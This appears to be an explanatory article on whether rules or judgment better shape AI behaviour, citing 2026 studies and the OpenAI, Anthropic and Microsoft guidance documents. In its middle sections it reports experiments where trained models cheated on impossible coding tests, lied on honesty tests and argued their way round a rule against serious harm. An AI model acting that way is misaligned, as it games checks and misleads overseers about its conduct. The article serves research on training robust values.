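Failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. With the matched models, safety on these prompts was the same, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

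Other researchers are working on similar responses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that give reasons and suggest safer alternatives.

These results suggest that much of the rigidity came from making the model choose between two responses based on the user's apparent intent. They do not show that vague standards work better than rules, because both of OpenAI's methods rely on detailed written policies. A written policy can allow partial answers and different degrees of violation, as long as a grader can judge them.

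### Does it help to explain the rules?

A developer can also keep the rules and teach the model the reasons for them. A model taught the reason for a rule might apply it more sensibly to cases the rule's writers did not foresee. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes two earlier studies from 2026 that support this idea. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. Kutasov and colleagues found that giving reasons can help trained behaviour carry over to new situations.

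Khursheed and colleagues tested whether the reasons still matter after training that rewards breaking the rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. The model must never game an evaluation, must be honest, must avoid helping with serious harm, must favour America and must prefer six listed cheeses to six others. (The last two rules make it easy to check whether the training worked, because the original model has no such preferences.) The constitutions differ mainly in the reasons they give:

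- The bare-rules constitution gives none.
- The assigned-rules constitution tells the model to follow the rules because they are in its constitution. It also tells the model not to accept arguments for exceptions, since only OpenAI can change the rules.
- The value-grounded constitution makes loyalty to America the core value and derives the other four rules from it. For example, the model should not game evaluations because America can win the AI race only if people trust its models.

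"Value-grounded" here therefore means grounded in national loyalty. A constitution grounded in concern for the user might produce different results. The assigned-rules constitution also adds the instruction about exceptions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reason.

Each model learned its constitution from synthetic documents and example answers, then went through reinforcement learning in which a grader checked its answers against the constitution. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses. When asked why, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution, while the value-grounded model cited benefits to America.

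The researchers then trained the assigned-rules and value-grounded models on coding tasks with loopholes. As a control, they trained both on ordinary coding tasks. In another experiment, they rewarded all three models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. These are some of the results, and lower is better in every row:

| Later training | Measure | Assigned rules | Value-grounded rules |
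|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lying on a test of honesty | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Coding with loopholes | Lying on a test of honesty | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| Coding with loopholes | Cheating on impossible coding tests | 52% | 13% |
| Ordinary coding | Cheating on impossible coding tests | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Disguised harmful requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests | 25–31% | 53–65% |

The researchers found no difference between the models beyond the variation between repeated runs, even though the gap between 52% and 13% seems like strong evidence for value-grounded rules, especially since the assigned-rules model had cheated on only 0.5% of these tests before the training. They trained each model this way three times and had to exclude one of the assigned-rules runs because its reasoning was missing on most turns.

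The last two rows favour assigned rules but are no more conclusive. The ordinary coding row comes from one run per model. The figures for harmful answers come from a version in which a grader enforced the constitution only on undisguised requests. In the main versions of that experiment, the models gave harmful answers about equally often. Because the researchers also trained each constitution into the model only once, they conclude that the reasons made little difference.

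None of the constitutions prevented the later training from working. Halfway through training on disguised requests, models with a constitution gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, their rate was almost as high as the original model's.

The models got around the rule against helping with "serious harm" by arguing in their reasoning that their rules did not apply. They did this in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One called a homemade blade "just a small weapon". Another decided that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because the crime was not violent. "Serious" has to be interpreted, and training rewarded interpretations that allowed an answer. The instruction against exceptions did not stop this, because a model could decide that the rule did not cover a request instead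 of making an exception to it.

### What developers now write down

Recent guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic relies more on judgment, although both companies keep some firm rules. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that such a framework is needed as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. An earlier version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request and included default guidance on tone and formatting.

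OpenAI dropped much of the Model Spec's style guidance in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model must still respect firm limits and human oversight. OpenAI reasons that capable models will encounter situations their instructions do not cover and will need judgment to handle them.

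Anthropic made a similar choice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. Even so, it generally prefers to cultivate values and judgment, and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. One of its arguments is that a model required to always recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

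Microsoft puts more weight on firm rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the company's draft code places human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail if the only alternative is to work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

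A rule about shutdown is easier to turn into a reward than a value such as care, because a program can check whether a model kept working after being told to stop. Judging whether an answer was caring takes a person or a grader.
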